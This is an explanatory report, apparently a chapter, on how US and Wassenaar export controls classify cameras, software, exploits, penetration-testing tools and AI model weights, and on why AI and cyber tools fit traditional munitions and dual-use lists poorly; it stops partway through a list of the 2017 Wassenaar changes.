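# Why AI and cyber tools are hard to place under traditional arms-control categories

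## How export control sorts goods, software and knowledge

Export control is the set of rules that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or knowledge go to a foreign place or person. It is a branch of arms control, but it limits what leaves a country and who gets it, while treaties limit what states may build or keep. Governments keep lists of controlled items. An exporter works out what an item is, looks for it on a list, and then checks where it is going and who will use it. Officials drew up the lists mainly for weapons, machine tools and sensors. They now also have to apply them to AI models and to programs that break into computers, and neither fits well. To show why, this section first explains the ordinary procedure, using the American version because it matters most for AI companies based in the United States.

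### Two lists, two departments

The United States runs two export control systems. One is the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers under the Arms Export Control Act. The ITAR contain the US Munitions List (USML), which has 21 categories of military items. According to the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a rule revising that list, an item belongs there if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage" or, for firearms, has an inherently military function. A typical category lists complete weapons first, then systems and parts, and finally technical data (the ITAR's term for controlled information about military items) and defense services (help given to a foreign person with such items).

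The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the other system, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its list is the Commerce Control List. The EAR are best known for covering dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or security uses, but they also cover less sensitive military items. They extend to almost everything else that the ITAR and a few specialized agencies don't control, including ordinary goods such as desk lamps.

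Under the ITAR, a company needs the State Department's approval to export a defense article to any country unless an exemption applies, whereas under the EAR, the need for approval depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. The ITAR also require manufacturers of defense articles to register even if they never export, and making a single article is enough to trigger this requirement, according to *General Policies and Processes* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of federal regulations.

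A criminal violation of either the Export Control Reform Act or the Arms Export Control Act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to BIS's *Penalties* for the first and the University of Rochester for the second. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $374,474 under the EAR and $1,271,078 under the ITAR (Federal Register), or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* (2026) explains that these 2025 amounts still apply because a government shutdown stopped the publication of the price data used for the yearly adjustment. For a large company, the limit of twice the transaction value matters far more than the fixed sum. In February 2026, Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed re-exports of chip-making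 equipment. That was twice the value of the transactions and the second-highest penalty in BIS's history, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS can also bar a company from taking part in exports altogether.

### One camera through the procedure

The Teledyne FLIR Tau 2 is a thermal camera core, a camera without a housing that other manufacturers build into their own products. The Department of Energy's *HRP Job Aid*, a guide to spotting export-controlled cameras, lists it as having a grid of 640 by 512 infrared detectors, taking 30 frames a second and costing $6,000.

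The exporter starts with the USML because BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774*, the official order of review, gives the ITAR precedence. If the USML describes an item, the exporter doesn't need to check the Commerce list. Category XII of eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* includes entries for infrared cameras. Some entries in the category are based on performance, so a mobile surveillance system that recognizes targets in real time at more than 3 km is a munition regardless of who ordered it. Others cover items because of their intended use, such as infrared goggles "specially designed" for a military end user or a camera core specially designed for another defense article.

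"Specially designed" is a two-part legal test that practitioners call catch and release. The catch part covers items whose development gave them the properties responsible for the controlled performance, as well as parts for use in a controlled item. The release part excludes some of these, such as certain parts that do the same job in ordinary commercial products. Under an additional rule in Category XII for military end users, a camera is not specially designed for the military if documents from the time of development establish that the company knew both soldiers and civilians would use it. A camera's classification can therefore depend as much on development records as on the hardware. The Tau 2 is classified on the civilian side, and is listed under a Commerce number in the Energy Department's guide.

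That number is an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. According to BIS's guide for exporters, it starts with a digit for one of ten categories and a letter for one of five product groups. Category 6 covers sensors and lasers. Group A is equipment. Software and knowledge have long had their own groups, D for software and E for "technology", the EAR's nearest equivalent to technical data. So a camera belongs in 6A, controlled software for cameras in 6D, and the know-how for producing cameras in 6E.

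The exporter checks the "600 series", a block of entries for military items that once fell under the ITAR, before reading through 6A. These entries take precedence over the rest of the Commerce list. The Tau 2 is not among them, so the exporter turns to entry 6A003, which covers cameras. In the eCFR text, paragraph b.4.b of that entry covers cameras built around a certain type of infrared detector array, but a note excludes any camera with a maximum rate of 9 frames a second or less. The Tau 2 runs at 30 frames a second, so it remains covered.

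Whether the sale needs a license also depends on the destination. Each entry lists reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and the BIS Commerce Country Chart plots these reasons against countries. An X where the reason's column meets the buyer's country means the sale needs a license, unless an exemption applies. Regional stability has two columns, and a camera with more than 111,000 detector elements, such as the Tau 2 with 327,680, falls under the stricter one. A 320 by 240 security camera from the same maker has 76,800 and falls under the less strict one, unless the buyer plans to embed it in another civil product.

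The exporter then checks the last category, license exceptions, which allow shipment without an application. Most are unavailable in this case. The exception for low-value shipments does not cover this kind of camera, and another, for strategic trade with partner countries, excludes one group of destinations. If no exception or exemption fits, the exporter must apply to BIS for a license and wait for a decision.

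The same camera is much easier to export at 9 frames a second. According to the Energy Department's guide, many manufacturers sell a given model in "fast video" and "slow video" versions. Because of its lower frame rate, the slow version drops to entry 6A993 and can go without a license to nearly every country not on the US list of state supporters of terrorism.

An item that matches no ECCN falls into a residual class called EAR99. Most EAR99 goods can be exported without a license, but some sales still need one because of who the buyer is. In April 2026 a California manufacturer settled with BIS over 18 sales of polyvinyl alcohol brushes, which are useful in making semiconductors. The sales totaled $400,088 and went to two Chinese companies on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties to which exports need special permission. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export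 control violations* (2026) reports a penalty of $1.7 million, which was suspended. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.7 Million Penalty for Export Violations*, BIS alleged that the company knew who the buyers were but did not know that EAR99 goods could need a license.

### Who decides

Exporters usually classify their own items. BIS's *CCL Order of Review Decision Tool* lists three ways to classify an item: ask the manufacturer, work it out oneself, or send BIS a classification request. The system depends on self-classification because no agency could examine every product on the market, but the exporter bears the risk of a mistake. That risk has grown recently. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that emphasizes enforcement and engages less with industry.

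A company that is unsure which of the two systems applies can file a commodity jurisdiction request with the State Department. The request form covers the item's specifications and the history of its design, development and use. State consults the Defense and Commerce Departments and considers the item's form, fit, function and performance. The company should get a preliminary response within 10 working days, and it may ask for faster handling if it has no final answer after 45 days. It can appeal twice within the department. A court challenge is unlikely to succeed because the ITAR exclude these decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge regulators.

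The boundary between the State and Commerce lists also moves. In January 2025 the State Department decided that certain anti-jam antennas no longer gave a critical military advantage, because civilian users increasingly wanted them to protect GPS reception. It removed one group of antennas from the USML and narrowed the entry for others, cutting one switching-speed threshold from 50 milliseconds to 1 millisecond. Commerce took over control of the antennas no longer listed. The change took effect that September, eight months after publication.

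Other countries also shape the lists. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on common lists of arms and dual-use items, and each state applies them through its own law. After Wassenaar's 2017 decisions, BIS revised 50 ECCNs, including the camera entry. Wassenaar issues no licenses and cannot stop a sale. The European Union's dual-use regulation (Regulation 2021/821) goes further by making one control list directly binding in every member state, although national authorities still grant most licenses. The EU list also places cameras under 6A003.

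### What the procedure takes for granted

Every step above relied on facts about the camera that nobody had to argue over. The first is that the camera stays the same. The Tau 2 has as many detectors when it arrives as when it left the factory, and an official who doubts the data sheet can test a unit. Under the ITAR, a munitions-list part even stays controlled after someone builds it into a larger civilian product. This is workable because an inspector can, in principle, open the product and find the part.

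The camera also has a recognizable purpose. Weapon sights, for example, have mounts and can withstand recoil. Where the hardware is ambiguous, there are usually contracts and design files, because someone paid for the development with a customer in mind.

Copies are also limited. Each camera requires a factory, materials and a few thousand dollars, so refusing a license keeps one from a buyer, at least until another supplier appears. BIS used to require a license to sell such cameras, including slow ones, to military users anywhere but Canada. In 2024 it dropped that requirement for a group of partner countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls for Cameras Revised*, BIS did so because it had approved thousands of these applications over a decade and because manufacturers outside the United States, including in China, now made the same goods. Hardware can become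 widely available too, but slowly enough for regulators to update the rules.

A parcel has an address and crosses a border at a definite moment. An export, in the basic sense, is a shipment or transmission out of the country, though US law also counts some disclosures to foreigners within the United States. For knowledge, the rules use paperwork to create a record like the one a parcel carries. An exporter who relies on an ITAR exemption to send technical data must mark the package or letter with that exemption. If the export is oral, visual or electronic, the exporter must instead complete a written certificate and keep it for five years. The records must name the end user and state the intended use, and the State Department monitors exports afterwards through its Blue Lantern program.

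Physical goods do not meet these assumptions perfectly. The brushes, for example, reached their listed buyers through distributors. Some software meets the assumptions fairly well, and a program sold under contract to a named customer fits them about as well as a camera does. Cadence Design Systems pleaded guilty to exporting chip-design software and hardware without a license, and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. Miller & Chevalier report that, according to BIS, Cadence had "reason to know" that its customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. The difficulty comes when several of the assumptions fail at once, and how many fail depends on the item.

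### Five items to try it on

A missile part such as a rocket nozzle, the shaped outlet that turns hot gas into thrust, is easy to classify. Category IV of the USML lists rocket and missile nozzles by name, with an extra marking for those usable in systems that can fly at least 300 km. A nozzle has a weight and a drawing, and somebody has to machine each one.

An exploit is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to make a system do something its owner did not permit. For example, a mail server might set aside memory for a short message without checking the message's length. An attacker may then be able to send a longer message, with the extra bytes carefully arranged, and make the server run instructions contained in it. An exploit may be a page of code or only a description that a competent programmer could turn into code. It can lose most of its value as soon as the vendor fixes the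 flaw.

A penetration-testing program packages intrusion techniques for people who break into networks with permission. A bank, for example, hires testers to attack its network using the program and report on what to repair. These programs commonly bundle exploits with tools for the later stages of an intrusion, such as controlling a compromised computer remotely. The testers' permission comes from their contract with the bank, and the program would run the same way for someone who had no permission.

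Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with a model's architecture (the design that determines how the numbers combine), make up a working AI model. A large model has billions or more. Training is expensive, but the resulting weights are stored as files that cost almost nothing to copy. People learn what a model can do mostly by running it, because nobody can read its abilities directly from the numbers. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

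Other developers offer a hosted model, keeping the weights on their own servers and letting users reach the model over the internet. A user in one country types a request, a data center possibly in another country runs the model, and the model's answer, the last of the five items, comes back as text. It might be a translation, a repaired program or a working exploit. The weights stay where they were, and the provider may know the user only by an account name, a payment method and a network address.

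## What counts as a weapon on the US Munitions List

Of those five items, only the rocket nozzle has its own entry on the US Munitions List (USML). An exploit, a penetration-testing program or a set of model weights can still fall under the ITAR if someone built it for a listed weapon, if it does something an entry describes, or if the State Department adds it to the list.

### The standard for listing

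The State Department's criteria for placing an article on the list have changed. The main test in an old Department of State text of the ITAR was whether an article was "inherently military in character". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (1999), an article first had to be designed or modified for a military application. It also had to have no predominant civil uses and no civilian equivalent of the same performance, unless its military or intelligence importance made control necessary.

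The current standard for listing an item is whether it provides a critical military or intelligence advantage, regardless of why anyone made it. Under the eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, the Department of State may also designate an item that matches the performance of an article already on the list. The department's August 2025 revision gives an inherently military function as an alternative ground for listing any weapon, not only firearms.

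Two decisions in that revision show how the standard works. State removed lead-free birdshot, which had been covered by an entry on projectiles with steel or tungsten cores, because it gave no critical advantage and had no inherently military function. State kept a new entry for large uncrewed underwater vessels. Commenters pointed out that oceanographers and oil companies use some of them, and State accepted that some had civil uses but said they still gave a critical advantage. The entry starts at 3,000 pounds, State's estimate of the smallest vessel that could carry significant weapons. An AI model could therefore be put on the list even if civilians use it widely.

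State considered what a buyer could easily do with such a vessel after the sale. But under the eCFR text, the intended use of an article after export is not, by itself, a factor in deciding whether the ITAR apply. For example, exporting a missile nozzle for a sculptor's exhibition requires State's approval, but exporting desk lamps to an army does not.

### The "specially designed" test

Some USML entries name an item, and others cover anything "specially designed" for a listed item or purpose. If both kinds fit, the exporter uses the entry that names the item. Category IV names rocket and missile nozzles, so the exporter doesn't have to check whether a nozzle is specially designed. The same entry covers a nozzle's parts only if they are specially designed.

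In the eCFR's *Specially designed*, the catch half of the test has two paragraphs. The first is for properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance, and the second is for any part, accessory or software for use in or with a defense article. On its own, the second paragraph would put every screw in a missile on the list, so five release paragraphs follow. A part or a piece of software escapes if any one of them applies:

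- State has already decided, in a commodity jurisdiction determination, that it belongs under the EAR.
- It is a fastener, washer, spacer, spring, wire or similar basic item, whatever its shape.
- It has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as something used in a product that has reached production and is not on the USML.
- Its developers knew that it would go into both USML items and other products.
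- Its developers made it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

Like the camera rule for military end users, the last two releases require documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or patent declarations. Without them, a product doesn't qualify for either release, however civilian it looks. A developer who deliberately avoided learning where a part would be used can't later claim to have had no product in mind. None of the five releases applies to complete weapons.

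A supplier makes a heat-resistant insert for the throat of a missile nozzle. The second catch paragraph covers the insert because it is a part for use in a defense article. No release applies, since no civilian product uses an equivalent and the supplier's contract names the missile. The bolts that hold the nozzle in place are for use in the same missile, but they are released because they are fasteners. A valve designed for both missile fuel lines and industrial gas plants is also released if the company's files from the time show that it was designed for both.

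The results are sensible, and if the supplier and State disagree, they have physical parts and dated documents to argue about.

### Entries that reach software

Several current USML entries cover software directly or cover machines whose important feature is software. The main ones in the eCFR text are these:

| Entry | What it covers | What decides whether a product falls under it |
|---|---|---|
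| XI(b) | Systems, equipment or software for gathering or analyzing signals intelligence | Purpose of development |
| XIII(b)(1) and (3) | Military or intelligence encryption and code-breaking software | Military or intelligence character |
| IX(b)(4) | Software that can simulate battle management, military test scenarios or the effects of listed weapons | Function |
| VI(f)(4) | Control systems for unmanned vessels that perceive, decide and navigate on their own | Function |
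| VIII(h)(8) | Flight controls that change an aircraft's path to reduce a hostile threat, without pilot input | Function |
| VIII(h)(12) | Drone control systems with swarming capability | Function |
| XI(a)(3)(xxii) | High-resolution radar that automatically recognizes targets, for example telling a tank from a car | Function |
| XII(c)(6)(iii) | Multispectral cameras that automatically classify military or intelligence targets | Function |

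Entries based on function apply regardless of the developer's purpose, so a civilian product can meet them by accident. For example, the entry for unmanned vessels describes a control system that avoids fixed and moving hazards and obeys the rules of the road without human intervention, which the maker of an autonomous cargo ship would also want. By contrast, the cryptography entry covers only military or intelligence systems. After long disputes in the 1990s, ordinary commercial encryption now falls under the Commerce Department.

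Software can also be covered as technical data. The eCFR's *Technical data* defines the term to include information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defense article, as well as software "directly related" to one. The definition excludes general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, and basic marketing descriptions. The USML categories for weapons and equipment have their own technical-data paragraphs, so a missile's flight software falls under Category IV without a separate entry.

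Neither AI nor cyber tools have an entry of their own. No line covers exploits, malicious software, AI models or model weights as such.

The closest categories fit cyber tools poorly. Category XI covers electronic warfare equipment that hinders the "operation, or effectiveness of adversary electronics". A lawyer could argue that this describes a program for wiping an air defense battery's computers, but the entry refers to systems and equipment, and its examples are jamming and countermeasures. Category XVIII covers weapons that disable electronic circuits remotely, but only with directed energy such as lasers or radio-frequency beams. Category XVII covers any classified article not listed elsewhere. It would include an attack program that a US agency wrote and classified, but not an unclassified program with identical code by an independent researcher.

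### The temporary fix to Category XI(b)

Category XI(b), the entry for signals intelligence, covers analysis software more directly than any other entry. The State Department has kept its present wording in force through temporary rules since 2015.

The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014) rewrote all of Category XI as part of a wider reform aimed at a "positive" list, which describes controlled items precisely and avoids catch-all entries where possible. During the consultation, a commenter asked for a separate paragraph on software for developing, operating, testing and repairing the equipment in the category. State refused because it believed the technical-data paragraph, XI(d), already covered such software.

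The new text took effect on December 30, 2014. State had meant to clarify paragraph (b) while keeping its scope, but it soon concluded that exporters could read the new wording to leave out "certain intelligence analytics software", which in its view had been on the list all along. On July 2, 2015, the State Department's *Temporary Modification of Category XI of the United States Munitions List* (2015) changed the paragraph again. The two wordings differ in two places:

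| | 2014 wording | Wording since July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of item | Electronic systems or equipment | Electronic systems, equipment or software |
| Purpose | Specially designed for intelligence purposes | The same |
| What it does with the electromagnetic spectrum | Collects, surveys, monitors or exploits it | The same, or analyzes and produces information from it |
| Countermeasures | Also covers items that counteract these activities | The same |

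A program could take recordings of military radio traffic and work out which transmitters belong to the same unit, running on ordinary office computers without connecting to an antenna. Under the 2014 wording, an exporter could argue that the program is neither a system nor equipment and that it collects nothing. Paragraph (d) might not apply either, because it covers software directly related to a listed article, and the exporter could say that this program serves no particular receiver. The 2015 wording closes both gaps. State's answer to the commenter the year before was about software that supports a piece of equipment, but here the software is the whole product.

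The State Department made the change under a provision that lets a deputy assistant secretary temporarily suspend or modify any part of the ITAR. The change was meant to last six months, until December 29, 2015, while the department worked on what it called a long-term solution. State promised to seek public comment on any permanent revision. In December 2015, it extended the change to August 30, 2017. Later rules extended it to August 30, 2026, and just before that date State extended it again to August 30, 2028, more than thirteen years after the change was made. State said that it and other agencies were still reviewing the USML, as the law requires them to do periodically. If State does nothing before the new deadline, the 2014 wording will return automatically.

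The practical effect on exporters has been small because the fuller wording has applied continuously since July 2015. Still, the case shows how hard it is to list software by purpose. State knew which programs it wanted to control and believed it already controlled them, but the description it wrote arguably left them out. More than a decade later, it still hasn't settled on a permanent description. The current wording covers any AI model built to analyze intercepted signals for an intelligence agency.

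### What a cyber weapon would be

To add an entry for cyber weapons, the State Department would first have to define them. *Cyber-Weapons* (2012), by Thomas Rid and Peter McBurney, defines a cyber weapon by its purpose, as computer code that is used, or designed to be used, to threaten or cause physical, functional or mental harm to structures, systems or living beings. Trey Herr's *PrEP* (2014) focuses on components. It describes malicious software as a combination of a propagation method that gets it to the target, exploits that get it past the target's protections, and a payload that acts once inside. Under Herr's definition, a cyber weapon has all three components, and its payload is designed to destroy something, physically or digitally.

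Stuxnet, the program discovered in 2010 that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, passes both tests. It spread through USB drives and local networks and used several Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Its payload changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Its creators plainly meant to cause damage, and they tailored the payload so closely to one type of installation that it did little on most of the other computers it infected.

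A stolen password fails both tests. It is a string of characters with no code, exploit or payload. Yet an intruder who logs in to a water plant's control system with an operator's password may be able to open valves from the plant's own menus, and the harm could be as real as the harm from a purpose-built program. A munitions list could not usefully name passwords, which become worthless as soon as someone changes them, so even a perfect definition of a cyber weapon would miss some cyberattacks.

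Both definitions are hard to apply to software that falls between these two cases. Under Rid and McBurney's, the same penetration-testing program could be a weapon when a saboteur uses it and a tool when a bank does, because its status can depend on how it is used. The State Department can't easily classify exports that way, because a buyer's intended use is not by itself a factor. Herr's definition gives an examiner something to look for in the code, but the user of a penetration-testing program often chooses the payload shortly before running it. An exploit alone would be a component. The USML lists many components, including missile nozzles, but a missile nozzle has little use without a missile, whereas an exploit can deliver either a destructive payload or a harmless one that a tester uses to show that the system is vulnerable.

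Both definitions are also narrower than State's standard. A program that silently copies a foreign ministry's files destroys nothing, so it isn't a weapon under either definition, but it could still meet State's standard by giving a critical intelligence advantage. An entry based on the scholarly definitions would leave out many of the tools governments most want to keep to themselves. The Wassenaar Arrangement avoided the word "weapon" and described intrusion software by what it does to a device's protections.

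### Three military uses of AI

Suppose a defense contractor trains a vision model to pick out tanks in infrared images from a missile's seeker, the sensor that guides the missile to its target. Category IV covers seekers specially designed for missiles. The model is software for use in one, so the second catch paragraph applies. The contract names the missile, which rules out the releases for mixed and general use, and no civilian product contains an equivalent. Even without the "specially designed" test, the model would probably be technical data, because it is software directly related to a defense article.

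Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a law firm commentary, similarly argues that an AI layer for identifying targets or guiding weapons is unlikely to count as commercially separable from the weapon, and that the case for ITAR control grows stronger as the two become more closely integrated.

Listing by purpose works about as well for this model as for the nozzle insert. Nobody needs to understand the weights to classify them, because the evidence of their purpose is in the contract, the test records and the seeker the model fits into. Some entries also treat funding as evidence of purpose. Category XII, for example, covers developmental infrared imaging systems funded by the Defense Department, unless they are already in production, the contract identifies them as for both civil and military use, or State has placed them under the EAR.

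But if the contractor began with an open-weight model and trained it further on images of tanks, only the adapted version is specially designed for the missile. The original remains available to anyone who wants to repeat the training.

**A commercial model later fitted to a drone.** Suppose a company trains a vision model to count cars and trucks at road junctions, and an army later installs it on an armed drone. The drone is on the USML. The model can stay off the list if documents show that its developers made it for traffic cameras or for general use, even though it is now software used with a defense article. It would also stay off if the company had known from the start that both armies and city governments would use it. The test readily releases items with a real civilian market, because otherwise the list would cover ordinary electronics.

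A start-up that kept no planning documents could be worse off than a competitor that kept them for the same product, because the last two releases depend on paperwork. If the company retrains its model to recognize artillery from the drone's camera, under a contract with the drone's maker, the new version looks much like the missile model in the first case. The company might then have two slightly different sets of weights, one under the ITAR and the other under the EAR.

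Purpose-based listing fails for a model trained to find vehicles in traffic images, because the model leaves the country before it has a military purpose. An army with competent engineers can buy or download it and do the last stage of training itself. Function-based entries help if the finished system does something specific enough to describe, such as coordinating a swarm. They can't separate civilian from military vehicle detection, because the model performs the same function at a road junction as on a battlefield.

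Army officers might use a general-purpose commercial language model to summarize reports, translate captured documents and draft plans. The developer did not make the model for any weapon, and no USML entry describes it. The army's intended use is not by itself a factor in deciding whether the list covers it. If a contractor connects the model to a command system that is specially designed to network listed weapons, Category XI covers the command system, but the unmodified model inside it can still be a general-purpose product.

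State could still control such a model through Category XXI, which is reserved for articles that no other entry describes. The director of State's Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy can place an article there until State amends the appropriate category. According to the eCFR, when State decides that an article's critical advantage warrants control there, it considers the article's function and performance and the controls that other countries impose. These criteria do not require a military purpose, so State could in principle designate a general model immediately. The underwater vessels suggest that civilian use would not by itself prevent designation.

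It is hard to decide where the list should end. For the vessels, the State Department could use weight and hours of independent operation as rough measures of military usefulness. A language model has no obvious equivalent, and the skills that help a staff officer also help an insurance clerk. During the 2014 rewrite, the department said it did not intend to list items in normal commercial use unless they gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage. A very capable model might be in normal commercial use and also provide such an advantage.

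Listing an AI model would also have severe consequences. The ITAR's approval requirement would apply even to exports to close allies. A listed part also stays controlled when it is built into a larger product. That rule is tolerable for a missile part, which few civilian products contain, but it would be very hard to apply to a model that thousands of companies build into their software. Category XXI gives the State Department the legal power to act in an emergency, but the USML is not a good permanent place for general-purpose AI.

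### Whether training on technical data makes a model controlled

Suppose a contractor trains a general model on missile drawings and maintenance manuals that count as technical data. Giving those files to foreign engineers, or sending them to a data center abroad for training, can already require approval, whatever the status of the finished model. It is much less clear whether the model's weights also become technical data.

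The regulations don't mention AI training. The eCFR definition of technical data requires either information needed for a defense article or software directly related to one, and whether a trained model's weights meet either test is debatable. If a user can retrieve an accurate drawing from the model, the weights look like an unusual way of storing that drawing. If training has only made the model better at reading engineering documents in general, the model is closer to an engineer who has learned a skill.

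Official guidance covers only related questions. BIS has told exporters that they may need a license to supply advanced chips if they know that someone will use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in certain countries, including China. This EAR rule concerns the supply of chips and the purpose of the model, and it does not make the resulting weights technical data under the ITAR. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that neither State nor Commerce has issued authoritative guidance on a model's answers.

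Lawyers have gone further, but their opinions don't bind the State Department. Friling Law says model weights *may* be controlled if they reflect the characteristics or operational capabilities of controlled systems, as may training data that encodes performance specifications, targeting parameters or the results of simulations based on controlled missions. In the firm's view, a file's status depends on the information it contains, regardless of file type. This seems right for a dataset, which someone can open and inspect, but it is harder to apply to weights because nobody can list all the information they contain.

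Tests of publicly available models suggest that training history is also a poor guide to classification. Just Security describes an experiment in which the Law Reform Institute, working with a former ITAR classification expert, asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of defense articles. Every model produced information that was likely to be technical data in at least one category, although the researchers did not build anything to check the answers. These were general models, which developers train largely on public material. A rule based only on whether technical data went into training could therefore miss models that produce such data anyway, while covering others that were trained on a few controlled manuals and retained nothing useful.

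Category V of the USML, which covers explosives and propellants, has a more promising rule. A controlled substance generally leaves the list when a manufacturer turns it into an uncontrolled product, provided nobody can easily recover the original by melting, sieving or similar means. Under a comparable rule for AI, the test would be whether a user can easily recover the technical data from a model's weights. The test would be imperfect, since an attempt to extract the data might fail only because the tester chose the wrong questions, but it would at least focus on what a foreign recipient gains. State has not adopted such a rule, and for now a developer who wants an official answer has to file a commodity jurisdiction request.

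## Telling an attack tool from a security tool

The Wassenaar Arrangement's control on intrusion software is the closest thing export law has to an entry for hacking tools. It is on the dual-use list, and Wassenaar members aimed it at companies that sell spyware to governments. The first version, from 2013, also covered programs and reports that people use to defend computers, and members took four years to agree on corrections.

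### Why Wassenaar members acted

During the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010, activists learned that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. Human rights organizations sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya, according to Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018). Privacy International and other campaign groups pressed the British government to restrict sales of software that could intercept email, instant messages and webcam images. In 2013 the British and French governments negotiated the addition of intrusion software and systems for monitoring internet traffic on a very large scale to the dual-use list. According to Export Law Blog, the UK first proposed the intrusion-software text.

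The best-known sellers were Gamma, which made FinFisher, and the Italian company Hacking Team. The digital-rights group Access Now used their catalogues and manuals to illustrate what the new control would cover. Each company's product combined a hidden program on the target's phone or computer, which copied data and carried out commands sent from elsewhere, with software that the customer, usually a police or intelligence agency, used to run the operation. According to Just Security, FinFisher's parent company told secret police agencies that its product got onto targets' machines through weaknesses in software update procedures.

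### The definition, clause by clause

Under the Wassenaar text, a program has to meet two conditions to be intrusion software.

- Its makers specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". The countermeasures include sandboxing, which confines a program to a small part of the system, and address space layout randomization, which shuffles the location of code in memory so that an attacker can't predict it.
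- It takes data from a computer or other network-capable device, changes data there, or alters the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside.

A note exempts some kinds of product, including debuggers and tools for reverse engineering.

Suppose an attacker takes over a mail server by sending it an overlong message. On a modern system, the exploit usually has to get past memory randomization, so it defeats a protective countermeasure. It then alters the execution path by making the server run instructions contained in the message, and so it qualifies as intrusion software.

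Intrusion software is not itself on the control list. The 2013 entries covered equipment and software designed or adapted to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, as well as the "technology" (know-how) for developing it. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* defended this structure because it controlled the software used to create, deliver and instruct malware, but not the malware on an infected device. According to *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014), the apparent reason for leaving out the malware itself was to let researchers keep exchanging samples.

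### Five items under the control

| Item | 2013 Wassenaar wording | US rules since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit for the mail server | Outside the control | Outside the control |
| Penetration-testing program that launches exploits | Covered | Covered, but often exportable without a license |
| Updater that patches programs while they run | Arguably covered | Excluded |
| Bug report to a foreign vendor, explaining how to exploit the flaw | Covered | Excluded |
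| Spyware control server | Covered | Covered |

The drafters had the spyware control server in mind, and the wording fits it well. A police agency uses the server to send instructions to infected phones and collect the data they return, and the server has no other purpose.

A penetration-testing program fits the wording of the 2013 entries as well as an attack tool does, since it launches exploits and then controls the computers it has entered. The entries didn't mention the network owner's consent, which distinguishes a test from an attack.

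The definition covered the updater by mistake. Some servers have to run around the clock, so engineers patch their programs in memory without stopping them. Bratus and colleagues explain that the patching software typically scans memory to find code that randomization has moved, then diverts the program to new instructions. The first step arguably defeats a protective countermeasure. Together, the two steps would make the patch intrusion software and the tool that delivers it a controlled item. The researchers also found this problem with Detours, a Microsoft library for intercepting a program's functions. Developers use Detours to patch, monitor and debug software, and malware authors use it too.

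Covering bug reports was a more serious mistake, because it made the control work against security. Vendors often need to see how an attack works before they can fix a flaw, and the technology entry covered unpublished explanations of this kind even when they were sent to the product's own maker. It did not cover a message saying only that a product has a flaw, because that is not know-how for developing an exploit.

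According to BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), the United States does not control unpublished, working exploits under the new entries, although military ones may fall under the US Munitions List. Bromley and Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (2026) reports that some other governments, using nearly identical wording, consider exploits covered. One official said the controls apply unless the transfer is part of disclosing a flaw so that it can be fixed. A company that sells exploits for use in spyware also said that the controls apply to its exports.

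Regulators can disagree about whether an exploit needs a license because the same code can be both intrusion software and a tool for delivering it. An exploit that only opens a phone so that spyware can enter fits both descriptions. The control entry covers delivery tools but not intrusion software itself. BIS treats such exploits as intrusion software, so they fall outside the entry. A regulator who gave more weight to delivery would require a license for the same file. Spyware companies need a steady supply of exploits, and the American reading leaves that supply largely outside a control meant for spyware.

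### The American proposal and retreat

The EU put the entries on its own list in 2014. The United States moved more slowly, and its first attempt was stricter than the Wassenaar text required. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, a rule proposed on May 20, 2015, would have required a license for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. It listed penetration-testing products among the items covered and included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" under the technology entry. Applicants would have had to give BIS the relevant source code on request.

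BIS also proposed a general policy of refusing export license applications for products with rootkit or zero-day capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a system, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about. Both are common in spyware, but a tester checking whether a bank would notice a skilled intruder may also need them.

BIS received almost 300 comments. According to its *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters argued that the entries described the intended items badly and covered too much. Many also objected to the licensing burden on legitimate work, and many warned that the technology entry could cripple security research. Symantec and FireEye, two large security companies, pointed out that their products "hook" into a system and modify its code, according to Hinck. Over a hundred members of Congress wrote to the president's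 national security adviser to oppose the rule, the law firm Wiggin and Dana reports.

The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said that the United States would try to have the intrusion-software controls removed from the Wassenaar list. That December the other members refused even a narrower wording. The US delegation, with the security researcher Katie Moussouris as a technical adviser, succeeded in December 2017. Members made three main changes:

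- They replaced "operation" and "communication with" by "command and control" in the entries for equipment and software.
- They excluded technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
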